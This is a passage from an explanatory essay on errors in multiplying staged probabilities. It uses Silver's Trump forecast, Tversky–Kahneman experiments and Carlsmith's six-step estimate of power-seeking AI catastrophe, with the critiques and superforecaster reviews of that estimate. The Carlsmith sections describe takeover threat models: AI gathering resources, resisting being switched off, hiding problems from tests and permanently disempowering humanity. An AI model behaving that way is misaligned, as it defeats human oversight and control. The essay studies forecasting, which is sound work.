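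Silver certainly knew about conditional probability, but Yudkowsky thinks that even people who try to apply it adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes our minds less than seeing one. In the example above, a forecaster at the fourth step has to move from even odds to 96% confidence that the world is favorable after only imagining three successes. Yudkowsky's explanation seems plausible, but the Trump forecast is weak evidence for it. The gap between 25% and 75% could just as well have arisen because Silver didn't try to condition on the earlier stages at all.

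### Cautious numbers and missing routes

Someone who conditions correctly can still go wrong by being too cautious at each step. When market prices put Trump's chances at about 75% with two stages left, they implied something like 90% for one stage and 80% for the other. Without a market price as support, a forecaster who published such numbers would have sounded overconfident. Yudkowsky thinks people who have read the research on overconfidence worry about this most.

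But a forecaster who never goes above 90% for any step cannot give more than about 35% to an outcome with ten steps, or about 12% to one with twenty, even if the outcome is nearly certain. Because each added step lowers the total, anyone who wants a low total also has a reason to list more steps.

Commenters on a repost of Yudkowsky's essay argued about whether this should worry anyone, given that most people are *over*confident. One said he was much more concerned about people who trust oversimplified models. But a chain of estimates can have both problems, because underconfident probabilities at every step multiply into a total that is far too extreme.

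The third error, leaving out other routes, comes from treating a list of steps as the only way to get somewhere. A chain gives the probability of one route, and the outcome's probability is larger:

P(outcome) = P(outcome by the listed route) + P(outcome by any other route)

Suppose a traveller going to a wedding by train has to catch three connecting trains, and she has an 80% chance of catching each one if she caught the earlier ones. Her chance of arriving by train is 0.8³, or about 51%. If she could get there by taxi in half of the cases where she misses a train, her total chance of getting to the wedding is about 76%.

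Arbital points out that Trump did not need the sixth stage, because he won enough delegates in the fifth to avoid a fight at the convention. But Yudkowsky did not think that omitting such routes to the nomination had played a critical part in Silver's forecast.

### Detailed stories that seem too likely

Psychologists had documented the opposite mistake decades earlier. People often judge two events together to be more probable than one of them alone, which is impossible. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called this the conjunction fallacy. In their best-known experiment, 142 undergraduates read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination and social justice, and 85% judged "bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" more probable than "bank teller".

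Perhaps some of them took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tried several ways of ruling this out. When they changed the wording to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% of a new group still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. When they asked which statement people would bet on for a $10 prize, 56% chose the worse bet. Training helped, but 36% of a group of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still made the error.

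Tversky and Kahneman found the same error among professional forecasters. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of whom worked as analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The geometric means were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion plus the suspension. In a similar test, students put the probability of a flood in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people at 2.2%, and the probability of such a flood caused by an earthquake in California at 3.1%.

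Tversky and Kahneman suggest that the estimates were higher because the invasion provides a reason for the break in relations. It is easier to judge how likely a break would be *after* an invasion than how likely both are together, and the first probability is higher. They warned that a scenario with plausible, causally linked steps can therefore seem more probable than a shorter version of itself, although adding details cannot make it more probable.

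People tend to overestimate the probability of an outcome when they hear the steps leading to it as a story, and to underestimate it when they give each step a cautious probability and multiply. Yudkowsky originally named the second mistake the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy" because he thought people made it while trying to avoid the first.

The two mistakes may be connected. People reportedly fail to multiply probabilities even when the events are independent, like a row of unrelated locks, and van Gelder (2016), in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, thinks Yudkowsky's analysis may help explain why. In ordinary life, early successes are usually a sign that later ones will follow. A habit of discounting long chains only slightly would then often work well, but it would lead people to overestimate the chance of success when the events are independent.

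### Missing branches and longer lists

A second group of experiments concerns lists of *alternative* causes, any of which would be enough. Engineers use diagrams called fault trees to sort everything that could go wrong with a machine into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested how people use a fault tree for a car that won't start. Its seven main branches included the battery, the fuel system and "all other problems". Some people saw the whole tree and estimated how many out of 100 failures each branch would account for. Others saw a version without three of the branches.

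Failures from the missing branches belonged under "all other problems", so the second group should have made that category much larger. Experienced mechanics increased it by only half as much as they should have, and people who weren't mechanics did worse. People also gave a branch more weight when it was split in two. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of the same effect, found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't fully adjust for what was missing.

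Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a general explanation. They proposed that people attach probabilities to *descriptions* of events, so that two descriptions of one event can get different probabilities. Each description has some "support", which is roughly the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of A, when the alternative is B, is:

P(A rather than B) = support for A / (support for A + support for B)

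For example, suppose "natural causes" has a support of 6 as an explanation for a death, and "unnatural causes" has a support of 4. Someone would then judge a natural death 60% likely. Replacing "natural causes" with "heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause" might raise its support to 8, and the judged probability to 67%. Tversky and Koehler call this *unpacking*. It can remind people of causes they had forgotten and draw attention to ones they already knew.

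Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 physicians at Stanford a description of a young woman with abdominal pain and told them that she had exactly one condition. Half of them gave probabilities for two diagnoses and for "none of the above". On average, they gave "none of the above" 50%. The other half had a list with three more diagnoses. Those three and "none of the above" covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the shorter list, but together they got 69% on average. The average probability for gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, was 31% with the shorter list and 16% with the longer one.

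In a second experiment, 52 physicians in Tel Aviv read about a patient who had just had a heart attack. Each of them judged only one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

Exactly one of these has to happen, so the total should have been 100%. The excess appears when the alternatives to the named outcome are grouped together without being named. People don't simply exaggerate the chance of whatever they are asked about. When medical students judged either the patient's chance of surviving in hospital or his chance of dying there, the two averages added up to 99%.

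The effect isn't universal. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, report experiments in which the probabilities of the parts sometimes added up to more than the probability of the whole and sometimes to less. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction from any cause was also well above the sum of their medians for the separate causes.

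The effect can reverse when a list includes numbers. Karmarkar and Kupor (2022), in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, told 376 people that the chance of catching an infection from a flea bite was 58%. One group read about a single kind of flea, a second read about seven kinds, and a third read about the seven kinds along with a probability for each, such as 8%. Everyone then rated how likely the infection was on an unnumbered slider that ran from 0 to 100. Naming seven kinds raised the average rating from 56 to 61, but adding their probabilities lowered it to 48. In another experiment, people read that a drug caused headaches in 70% of people through one protein. Ratings of a headache's likelihood were lower when the description added that the drug caused headaches in another 0.001% through a second protein.

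Karmarkar and Kupor's participants read someone else's probabilities rather than estimating their own, so the results apply more to people who read a decomposition than to people who make one. A reader who sees a 50% risk split into ten small risks may be less worried than one who sees only the total, even if the arithmetic is right.

### Chains push totals down and lists push them up

People tend to give moderate probabilities to the parts they are shown, and the effect on the overall probability depends on how the parts combine. Adding a step to a chain lowers the overall probability because every step has to happen, while adding an alternative route raises it because one success is enough. The table assumes that each step in the chain has an 80% chance if the earlier ones succeeded, and that each alternative route has a 5% chance regardless of the others.

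| Number of parts | All steps of the chain happen | At least one route works |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 10% |
| 5 | 33% | 23% |
| 10 | 11% | 40% |
| 20 | 1% | 64% |

All of these totals could be right. But if the steps should be given 95%, or most of the routes 0.1%, a long enough breakdown will turn a small bias in each part into a huge error in the total.

Ignoring how the parts are connected makes both problems worse, pushing a chain's total too low and a list's total too high. Suppose that in one world out of five, ten routes each have a 25% chance of working, and in the other four none can work. Each route has a 5% chance overall. If the routes were independent, the chance that at least one works would be about 40%, but it is only about 19% because they tend to work in the same world.

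Breaking the opposite outcome into stages reverses the bias, as in the debate about extinction. Where Silver listed what Trump had to survive, a Trump supporter in August 2015 could have listed what had to happen for the party to stop him: the weaker rivals had to drop out early, donors had to agree on a single alternative, the rivals' voters had to move to that person, and all this had to happen before Trump had too many delegates. At even odds for each, the party had a 6% chance of stopping him, which leaves Trump with 94%, an estimate no better than Silver's.

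A weighted average of scenarios, like the one that combined LEAP's forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress, doesn't have this problem, because it stays between the lowest and highest conditional forecasts no matter how many scenarios are added.

### When decomposition improves estimates

The experiments on unpacking show that people are inconsistent, but usually not which description leads to the better answer. The extra diagnoses may well have improved the Stanford physicians' judgment. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend spelling out the alternatives to a favorite diagnosis to reduce overconfidence.

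Questions with known answers are more informative. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, studied whether people estimate quantities better when they break them into parts and multiply. Someone guessing how many car tires a country buys each year could estimate the number of cars, the tires on each car and the share that drivers replace in a year. MacGregor and Armstrong expected this to help only when the quantity is extreme and people are very unsure of it. When they reanalyzed two earlier studies, they found that splitting had improved accuracy on nine problems of that kind but not on six others. They then ran new experiments, in which 280 people made 1,078 estimates on 10 problems, and again found that splitting helped with extreme and uncertain quantities.

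Multiplying estimates of the parts makes sense if their errors are independent, because some estimates will be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. Suppose a direct guess is typically wrong by a factor of ten, while each of three parts is typically wrong by a factor of two. The product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 2^√3, or 3.3. But if all three parts are too low by a factor of two, the errors don't cancel and the product is too low by a factor of eight.

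These experiments tested estimates of quantities, and nobody in them had to judge how likely a fourth step would be after three surprising successes. The results may therefore not support decomposing an estimate of extinction risk, even though extinction is extreme and uncertain. The errors Yudkowsky describes also mostly point in one direction, so they would compound instead of canceling.

### What the label leaves open

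In the same post, Yudkowsky also attacks Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the probability that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them, will work. Kaufman had listed about 30 things that could go wrong. Yudkowsky called this an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the fallacy. He said Kaufman had ignored the earlier successes and the alternative routes, but he didn't identify any specific number as wrong.

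In a reply below the repost, Kaufman said that all his probabilities *were* conditional on nothing having gone wrong earlier, though he hadn't made this clear enough. He said he had left out other routes on purpose because he thought one was far more likely than the rest. He also objected to the suggestion that he wanted a low answer, saying that before he tried the calculation, two friends had almost convinced him that cryonics would work. He asked to see more examples of people using the method, and whether it had helped them, before anyone called it a fallacy.

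Several commenters agreed with him. One thought the name makes it unclear whether the fallacy is breaking an event into stages at all or making the particular mistakes Yudkowsky describes. Another said that once a pattern is called a fallacy, people can point out that an argument fits it and feel no need to explain what is wrong with the argument. In a quoted comment, a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, which identified the superforecasters, said that its top forecasters used this method all the time. That is only one person's recollection, but it is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's advice never to reason this way.

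The chain rule is a theorem, so a wrong total always comes from a wrong input. Either a step has too low a probability given the earlier ones, or a step isn't necessary, or the outcome can come about in another way. The criticism of Silver is specific enough to locate such an error, because it disputes the last two stages and compares 25% with a market price of about 75%. Simply remarking that an argument has many stages, as people have also done with Joseph Carlsmith's six-step estimate of AI catastrophe, doesn't identify a wrong input.

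One commenter made a more specific argument against Kaufman. By Kaufman's numbers, there was only about a 3% chance that every step through freezing and storage would go well. If they all did, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry, that would also make most of the later steps more likely to succeed. The commenter doubted that anyone could make this adjustment properly for 30 steps in a row.

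Another commenter's main disagreement, which was separate from Yudkowsky's three errors, was that Kaufman had given too much probability to something "other" going wrong. Kaufman had already lowered that probability in a later version, because discussing the list with people had made him more confident that it was complete. He had also dropped the steps he thought were very likely to succeed. That is a sensible precaution, because small differences in the probabilities of such steps add up. Ten steps at 95% cut a total by 40%, while ten at 99.5% cut it by only 5%. The smaller "other" category is harder to judge. Kaufman may have been right about his list, but the mechanics who saw the shortened fault tree underestimated how much was missing from it.

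## Carlsmith's six-step estimate of AI catastrophe

Joseph Carlsmith wrote the best-known chain of probabilities about AI while working at the foundation Open Philanthropy. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he multiplied six probabilities to estimate how likely AI systems are to take power from humanity by 2070, and got about 5%. He chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live until then. He knew Yudkowsky's criticism of such chains and took some precautions against it.

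The argument is about "APS" systems, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. It makes plans to achieve objectives, using a model of the world accurate enough to predict how having more power would affect those plans. AlphaGo doesn't qualify, because it models only the Go board.

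Carlsmith's worry starts from *instrumental convergence*, the idea that power helps with almost any objective. An AI whose objectives differ from what its makers intended would have a reason to gather resources and keep people from switching it off, even without hostility toward them.

### The six steps

Each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have come true. The short names are Carlsmith's, and the last column gives the running product of the probabilities.

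| Step | What happens by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | "It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems" | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | "There will be strong incentives to build APS systems" | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that never seek power in unintended ways once in use are "much harder" to develop than systems that do, but look "at least superficially attractive to deploy anyway" | 40% | 21% |
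| High-impact failures | Some systems in use "seek power in misaligned and high-impact ways", for example doing over $1 trillion of damage between them | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | This grows "to the point of permanently disempowering ~all of humanity" | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | "This will constitute an existential catastrophe" | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith guessed 65% for timelines, drawing on expert surveys and his colleagues' research, including Cotra's forecast. He gave 80% for incentives because many tasks people want AI to do seem to need planning and an understanding of the world. Most of the other 20% is for a future in which collections of specialized systems do this work instead.

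Carlsmith gave the alignment difficulty step a probability of only 40%, although he expects it to be very hard to build an AI that would never seek power under any circumstances. This is hard because developers choose systems that perform well on tests, without directly controlling or understanding the objectives those systems end up with. But an AI only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and its developers can restrict those. Testing should also catch many problems, unless the AI deliberately hides them.

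Carlsmith gave a 65% probability to high-impact failures, which he defined as those causing more than a trillion dollars of damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. He expects smaller accidents to come first and make people more careful, and companies have good reasons to avoid such a large mistake, but some developers will be less careful than others, and the careful ones will feel pressure to keep up. He gave a lower probability, 40%, to these failures leading to human disempowerment, because the world might still contain the damage. The last step is whether disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, which he said he had thought little about. It isn't quite certain because the AI systems that took over might conceivably create a good future.

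Carlsmith asked readers not to put much weight on these numbers. His low and high guesses for the steps gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also thought the steps were too imprecise for a prediction market, and a later online exchange about incentives supports him. One critic described the 80% as the chance that anyone would try to build AI agents, then accepted the correction that it referred to strong incentives to build APS systems, which is a narrower claim. Two others discussed a bet on the step, but one thought spending of $1 billion a year would count as a strong incentive, while the other meant something much larger.

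### From 5% to more than 10%

By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised his total to more than 10%. In a later essay, he explained that he had given APS systems a 65% chance of existing by 2070, so his earlier total of 5% implied a risk of only about 8% (5% / 65%) *if they exist*. When he imagined facing machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than that.

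Someone who gives an event a 5% probability should see at most a 50% chance of ever raising that estimate to 10%. Their current estimate should equal the average of their possible future estimates, and even if the estimate fell to zero in every other case, that average would be 0.5 × 10% = 5%. Carlsmith wasn't sure he had seen enough new evidence to justify doubling his estimate, and thought he might simply have been wrong in 2021.

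Small changes to the steps can double the total. If the probabilities for timelines and catastrophe stay the same and the four between them rise to 95%, 48%, 77% and 48%, the total becomes 10.4%. No change is larger than 15 percentage points, and most people would struggle to say why 48% is a better figure than 40%. Carlsmith found the problem by comparing the total with his expectations, and he couldn't have found it by examining each step separately.

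### The superforecasters' answers

Open Philanthropy then paid Good Judgment $231,000 to have superforecasters review the report and make their own forecasts. Twenty-one of them wrote reviews, working alone at first, and then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters added forecasts. Everyone could update their forecasts in May 2023. Carlsmith gives the final medians in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

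| | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six figures | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Overall probability given | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three steps. Their figures give a 42% chance that people will be able to build APS systems, have strong reasons to, and find safe ones much harder to make than dangerous ones, compared with 21% from Carlsmith's figures. But Carlsmith's combined probability for the last three steps is about 50 times theirs. The largest single difference, a factor of eight, is over whether a trillion-dollar failure would grow into a permanent loss of human control.

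The superforecasters already accepted that advanced AI was coming. Someone who saw only the totals of 5% and 1% might think they doubted it and try to persuade them with evidence of rapid progress. The two sides in that year's adversarial collaboration disagreed in the same way.

On the last step, the superforecasters gave only a 40% chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, while Carlsmith gave 95%. He regards this largely as a question of ethics, on which he sees less reason to defer to people with good forecasting records. Replacing their 40% with his 95% would raise the product of their estimates only from 0.2% to 0.5%, so most of the disagreement comes from the earlier steps, which are about what would happen.

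Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters for a more direct forecast, the probability of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 *if AGI arrives by 2070*, and they gave 6%. The 1% is for a catastrophe by 2070 in which all six steps come true, and it includes the possibility that nobody can build APS systems by then. The superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a 40% chance, so without that condition the 6% becomes roughly 0.4 × 6% = 2.4%, plus any risk from AGI that arrives later. The extra 130 years and the wider range of catastrophes could easily explain the rest of the difference. Carlsmith was less sure that the superforecasters' 80% for APS systems and 40% for AGI were consistent. AGI may be harder to build, but he wondered whether it was that much harder.

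Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little. The written reviews had not persuaded him, the superforecasters had less of a track record on questions about the distant future, and he already knew that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. But he became somewhat more skeptical of his reasoning, because higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more confident in it.

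### Averaging before or after multiplying

The superforecasters' overall figure was five times the product of their medians. One possible reason is the problem that also affects LEAP's medians: combining a group's averages can give a different total from averaging each person's own result. Two people and two steps are enough to show how large the difference can be:

| | AI does great damage | The damage leads to loss of control | Both |
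|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Emil | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 41% |

Multiplying the averages for the two steps gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, well below the 41% that Dina and Emil give on average. Now suppose they worry about different steps, so that Dina gives 90% and 10% while Emil gives 10% and 90%. Each then has a total of 9%, but the averages for the steps are still 50%, and multiplying them still gives 25%. For two steps, the general rule is:

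average of the products = product of the averages + covariance

The covariance measures whether people who give a high figure for one step tend to give a high one for the other. It is +16 percentage points in the first case and −16 in the second.

If some superforecasters were worried about every step and others about none, multiplying the group's figures would give too low a total, as with Dina and Emil in the table. But the gap between 0.2% and 1% could also have come from individuals whose direct estimates differed from the product of their own six answers. The survey asked participants whether the two differed, and anyone who trusted their direct estimate more could have given that.

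The effect is easier to see in the reviews that Open Philanthropy had collected from 12 researchers and other readers, which Carlsmith lists in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Nine of them gave a figure for all six steps. Depending on how one combines their answers, the group's probability is:

| | Using means | Using medians |
|---|---|---|
| Average each step, then multiply | 5.6% | 9.6% |
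| Multiply each person's answers, then average | 11% | 3.5% |

Multiplying each reviewer's six probabilities and then taking the mean of the results gives a higher total than multiplying the mean for each step, because a couple of reviewers gave high figures for nearly everything. With medians, multiplying first gives a lower total. Most of the nine reviewers seriously doubted at least one step, but they doubted different ones. The median for each step doesn't reflect a doubt that only a few reviewers share, so the product of the six medians is higher than the typical reviewer's own answers imply. Multiplying each reviewer's answers first avoids this problem, but it still leaves a choice between the mean, 11%, and the median, 3.5%.

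A single forecaster who is unsure about every step faces a similar choice. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, Bates warned that means are misleading when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the risk was about 1.6%, and he thought the true risk was more likely than not below 3%. But a decision should use the mean. Suppose a bridge has a 60% chance of being sound, with a 0.1% risk of collapsing during a crossing, and a 40% chance of being faulty, with a 20% risk. The risk is probably below 3%, but the average over both cases gives a driver about an 8% chance of being on the bridge when it collapses.

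### Three steps or six

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought Carlsmith's 5% estimate was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he began with a three-step version from Carlsmith's appendix: people can build APS systems, safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones, and the dangerous ones cause an existential catastrophe. Soares gave these steps 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. His quick guesses for the full six steps were 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to about 69%.

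So adding three steps lowered the estimate by eight percentage points, even for someone who was on guard against the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith's own totals are close, at 4.6% for three steps and 5.1% for six, but he deliberately made his answers consistent, so the match reflects his care and is not evidence for or against 5%.

Soares suspected that Carlsmith's answer came largely from the number of steps. People who give each step about 50%, as Silver did, get 1.6% from six steps and 12.5% from three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, which gives the suspicion some support, but his estimates for the steps range from 40% to 95%, and he gave reasons for each. Soares's more specific objections are stronger. For example, he thought an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would rarely be too weak to kill everyone. Carlsmith replied that he was considering a higher probability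 for disempowerment for a similar reason.

Carlsmith defended using several steps by answering that some claims require several things to happen. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and soon afterward be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, it is right to split the prediction into parts and multiply their probabilities. Leaving such a claim whole can hide how much it requires. He thought AI catastrophe needed about three steps at minimum, because people can reasonably have separate doubts about whether advanced AI will arrive, whether making it safe is hard, and whether humanity will fail to make it safe.

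He accepted that a common cause could connect the steps, and thought a good breakdown would make that cause its own step. For Trump's nomination, that step might have been whether Trump was a very effective campaigner. For AI, he suggested very sudden progress or general incompetence in society's response. But he saw little reason for the technical difficulty of alignment to depend on when AI arrives or how well governments react.

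Carlsmith had also tried reversing the argument by listing steps that lead to humanity being fine. Soares pointed out that this changed nothing, because any one of those steps was enough for safety. He thought a fairer test would list things that *all* have to go right. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and researchers who take alignment seriously and know what they are doing. Someone might give these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares stressed that these were not his own numbers.

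Carlsmith found the example helpful but denied that survival requires all three. For instance, a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. If humanity had a 50% chance of surviving when at least one of the three was missing, its total chance would be 22.5% + 0.775 × 50%, or about 61%. The list therefore leaves out other routes to survival, just as Carlsmith's original chain leaves out other routes to catastrophe.

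### Catastrophes that skip a step

Carlsmith acknowledged from the start that his 5% was a lower bound, because his steps left out some routes to catastrophe. Someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or deploy one by accident. Systems that don't meet the APS definition might also seek power. He would have added only a percentage point or two for such cases. He thought few stories about AI taking over could avoid his steps, because almost all of them include the trillion dollars of damage, the loss of control and the judgment that this is a catastrophe.

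Other reviewers had a larger gap between the product of their six answers and their overall estimate. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, had a product of 30% but put the risk of any AI-caused existential catastrophe, including those without power-seeking, at 35% to 40%. Daniel Kokotajlo's answers multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. Kokotajlo was also worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, so part of that difference may be a correction for it.

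Lifland's main complaint was that Carlsmith should have asked how humanity could reach safety rather than how it might avoid a disaster. Reaching safety means getting to a position from which a good outcome is very likely. In such a position, the leading developers might have agreed to slow down and be able to stop everyone else from deploying dangerous systems. Lifland thought Carlsmith's steps lead readers to picture one AI, or one group of them, going wrong, and to forget how many developers there are. If 20 developers each have an independent 90% chance of never deploying a dangerous system, the chance that none of them ever deploys one is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

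Carlsmith agreed that humanity needs to reach a state where nobody deploys AI that would disempower it, and that he could have emphasized this more. But he thought a good future was too broad a target, because it also depends on how people use safe AI and on dangers unrelated to AI. Lifland replied that one could leave out those factors and still ask which situations would be stable. That seems right, and asking about stability would probably change people's answers about high-impact failures most, since a single careless developer could cause one.

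### Doubts about power-seeking

At the other extreme, the philosopher David Thorstad put the total at 0.00002%, or one in five million. He gave a 75% chance that people would be able to build APS systems by 2070. His total is so low almost entirely because of two steps, alignment difficulty (0.1%) and disempowerment (0.5%). His other four answers multiply to about 4%.

Thorstad wanted a better argument for instrumental convergence, and Carlsmith has conceded that his discussion of it is among the weakest parts of the report. Even if power is useful for almost any goal, it's unclear how much of it an AI would try to get, or whether it would fight people for it. Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems with a wide range of goals would seek power. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to such theorems and applies them to two well-known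 ones, including one that Soares co-wrote. Among the other reviewers, Ben Garfinkel thought it might be easy in practice to select AI systems that don't seek power, and gave the alignment difficulty step a probability of 15%. Ben Levinstein pointed out that human beings, the most intelligent agents we know, aren't especially power-seeking.

These are good reasons to give alignment difficulty a low probability, but weaker reasons for an estimate of one in five million. The 0.5% for disempowerment assumes that safe systems turned out to be much harder to build and that AI systems then seized enough power to do a trillion dollars of damage. Doubt that AI would seek power at all can't support that figure, because in this scenario it already has. Thorstad does have a separate defense, which is that he doubts any loss of power would be *permanent*. Still, an estimate that small leaves little room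 for error. By the rule that made Carlsmith uneasy about doubling his own estimate, someone whose estimate is one in five million should see at most a one in 10,000 chance of ever raising it to 0.2%.

Thorstad has since called his number too generous, and he doubts that estimating the risk makes methodological sense at all. But even someone who rejects the total can use the steps to organize evidence. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) matches its claims to Carlsmith's steps and considers only some of them in detail.

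People who give the same total can also disagree about the individual steps. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer at an AI research team both put the overall risk at 2%. Wallace gave only a 10% chance that people would be able to build APS systems by 2070, but he gave 95% to high-impact failures and 75% to disempowerment if the earlier steps came true. The engineer gave 90% to people being able to build APS systems by 2070 and only 10% to high-impact failures. If it became clear tomorrow that people could build APS systems, Wallace's answers would imply a risk of about 17% that humanity loses control, and the engineer's would imply about 2.5%.

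## Near-term questions that would change forecasts of AI extinction

Wallace and the engineer both gave 2%, but the same news would alarm one of them much more than the other. Forecasters can look for such differences in advance by asking each person which events would change their mind, and by how much. A *conditional tree* records the answers. It starts with a probability for a distant outcome, such as AI-caused extinction by 2100, and branches at earlier, observable events. At each branch, the forecaster gives the probability of the event and a new probability for the distant outcome.

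The events only have to be informative and need not be steps on the way to extinction, as those in Carlsmith's chain are. For example, knowing the average global temperature in 2040 would help someone forecast deaths from climate change by 2100. A nearer question whose answer would change the distant forecast is called a *crux*.

### How much an answer is worth

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) rates possible cruxes by *value of information*, a measure that combines how likely an event is with how much people would change their forecasts on learning whether it happened. An event that would terrify everyone is a poor crux if it almost certainly won't happen, because people will probably learn only that it didn't. So is an event with even odds if neither outcome would change anyone's forecast.

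Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction at 3% and the chance of an indicator event at 10%. If the event happens, they will raise their estimate of the risk to 12%, and if it doesn't, they will lower it to 2%. These numbers are consistent, since 0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 2% = 3%.

Value of information is the improvement this person expects in their logarithmic score on the extinction question from learning the answer. If they move from an old probability *p* to a new one *q*, and *q* is right, the expected improvement is a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

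KL(q‖p) = q × ln(q / p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

Writing *U* for extinction and *c* for the indicator, the value of information weights the two possible improvements by how likely they are:

VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U given c)‖P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U given not c)‖P(U))

In the example, moving from 3% to 12% is worth 0.0807 nats, and moving from 3% to 2% is worth 0.0019 nats. The value of information is therefore:

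0.1 × 0.0807 + 0.9 × 0.0019 ≈ 0.0098 nats

This means little on its own, so McCaslin and colleagues divide it by the value of the best possible answer, which would come from an oracle who knows whether extinction will happen. That value is the *entropy* of the original forecast:

H(U) = −P(U) × ln P(U) − (1 − P(U)) × ln(1 − P(U))

percentage of maximum = VOI / H(U)

The entropy of a 3% forecast is 0.135 nats, so the indicator is worth 0.0098 / 0.135, or about 7.3% of the maximum. A yes would quadruple this person's estimate, but on average more than 90% of their uncertainty would remain, mainly because the likely answer is no.

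The percentage also makes it fairer to compare people with very different forecasts. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million is already almost certain that it won't happen, so no question can be worth much to them in absolute terms.

### Seventy-five questions from 24 interviews

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each, to see whether interviews could produce better questions than the ones people already forecast online. Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction by 2100, defined as in the XPT, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would raise that probability a lot. Most named events for three dates, typically 2030, 2050 and 2070. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

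Staff then turned the ideas into 75 forecasting questions, some of which they never finished writing. One interviewee had imagined AI taking away many people's control over their own lives, as if it had blacklisted them. The finished question resolves yes if any of several things happens in some country by 2030. For example, it resolves yes if AI systems cut off at least 1% of the population from much of their money for a year, or prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens from voting in a democracy's national election.

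Eight superforecasters, all with low estimates of the risk, spent about a minute on each question. McCaslin et al. chose a shorter list using these quick answers and rankings by five colleagues who knew the views of worried experts. The superforecasters later spent about 20 minutes each on 13 of the interview questions. They also rated ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold.

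Among questions that resolve by about 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. A difference this large would be unlikely if the two sets were equally informative (p = .025). For questions that resolve later, the ratio was eleven, but there were so few of them that the difference could easily be due to chance (p = .10).

The popular questions were easy to improve on, because people had picked them for being interesting rather than for what they reveal about extinction. Two of them, on whether AI could make a good full-length film and whether a language model could beat a top chess player, were worth 0.00% of the maximum. The average interview question for 2030 was worth 1.2% of the maximum. Interviews seem to be a good way to find better questions, but even the better ones leave superforecasters about as unsure as before.

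### What superforecasters and experts wanted to know

Eleven experts also rated questions. Each saw only a random selection, so every question got between four and six expert answers. The experts' average probability of extinction was 16.8%, compared with 0.25% for the superforecasters. The table gives the average value of some of the questions as a percentage of the maximum.

| Event | By | Superforecasters | Experts |
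|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response barely lowers the risk of a repeat | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
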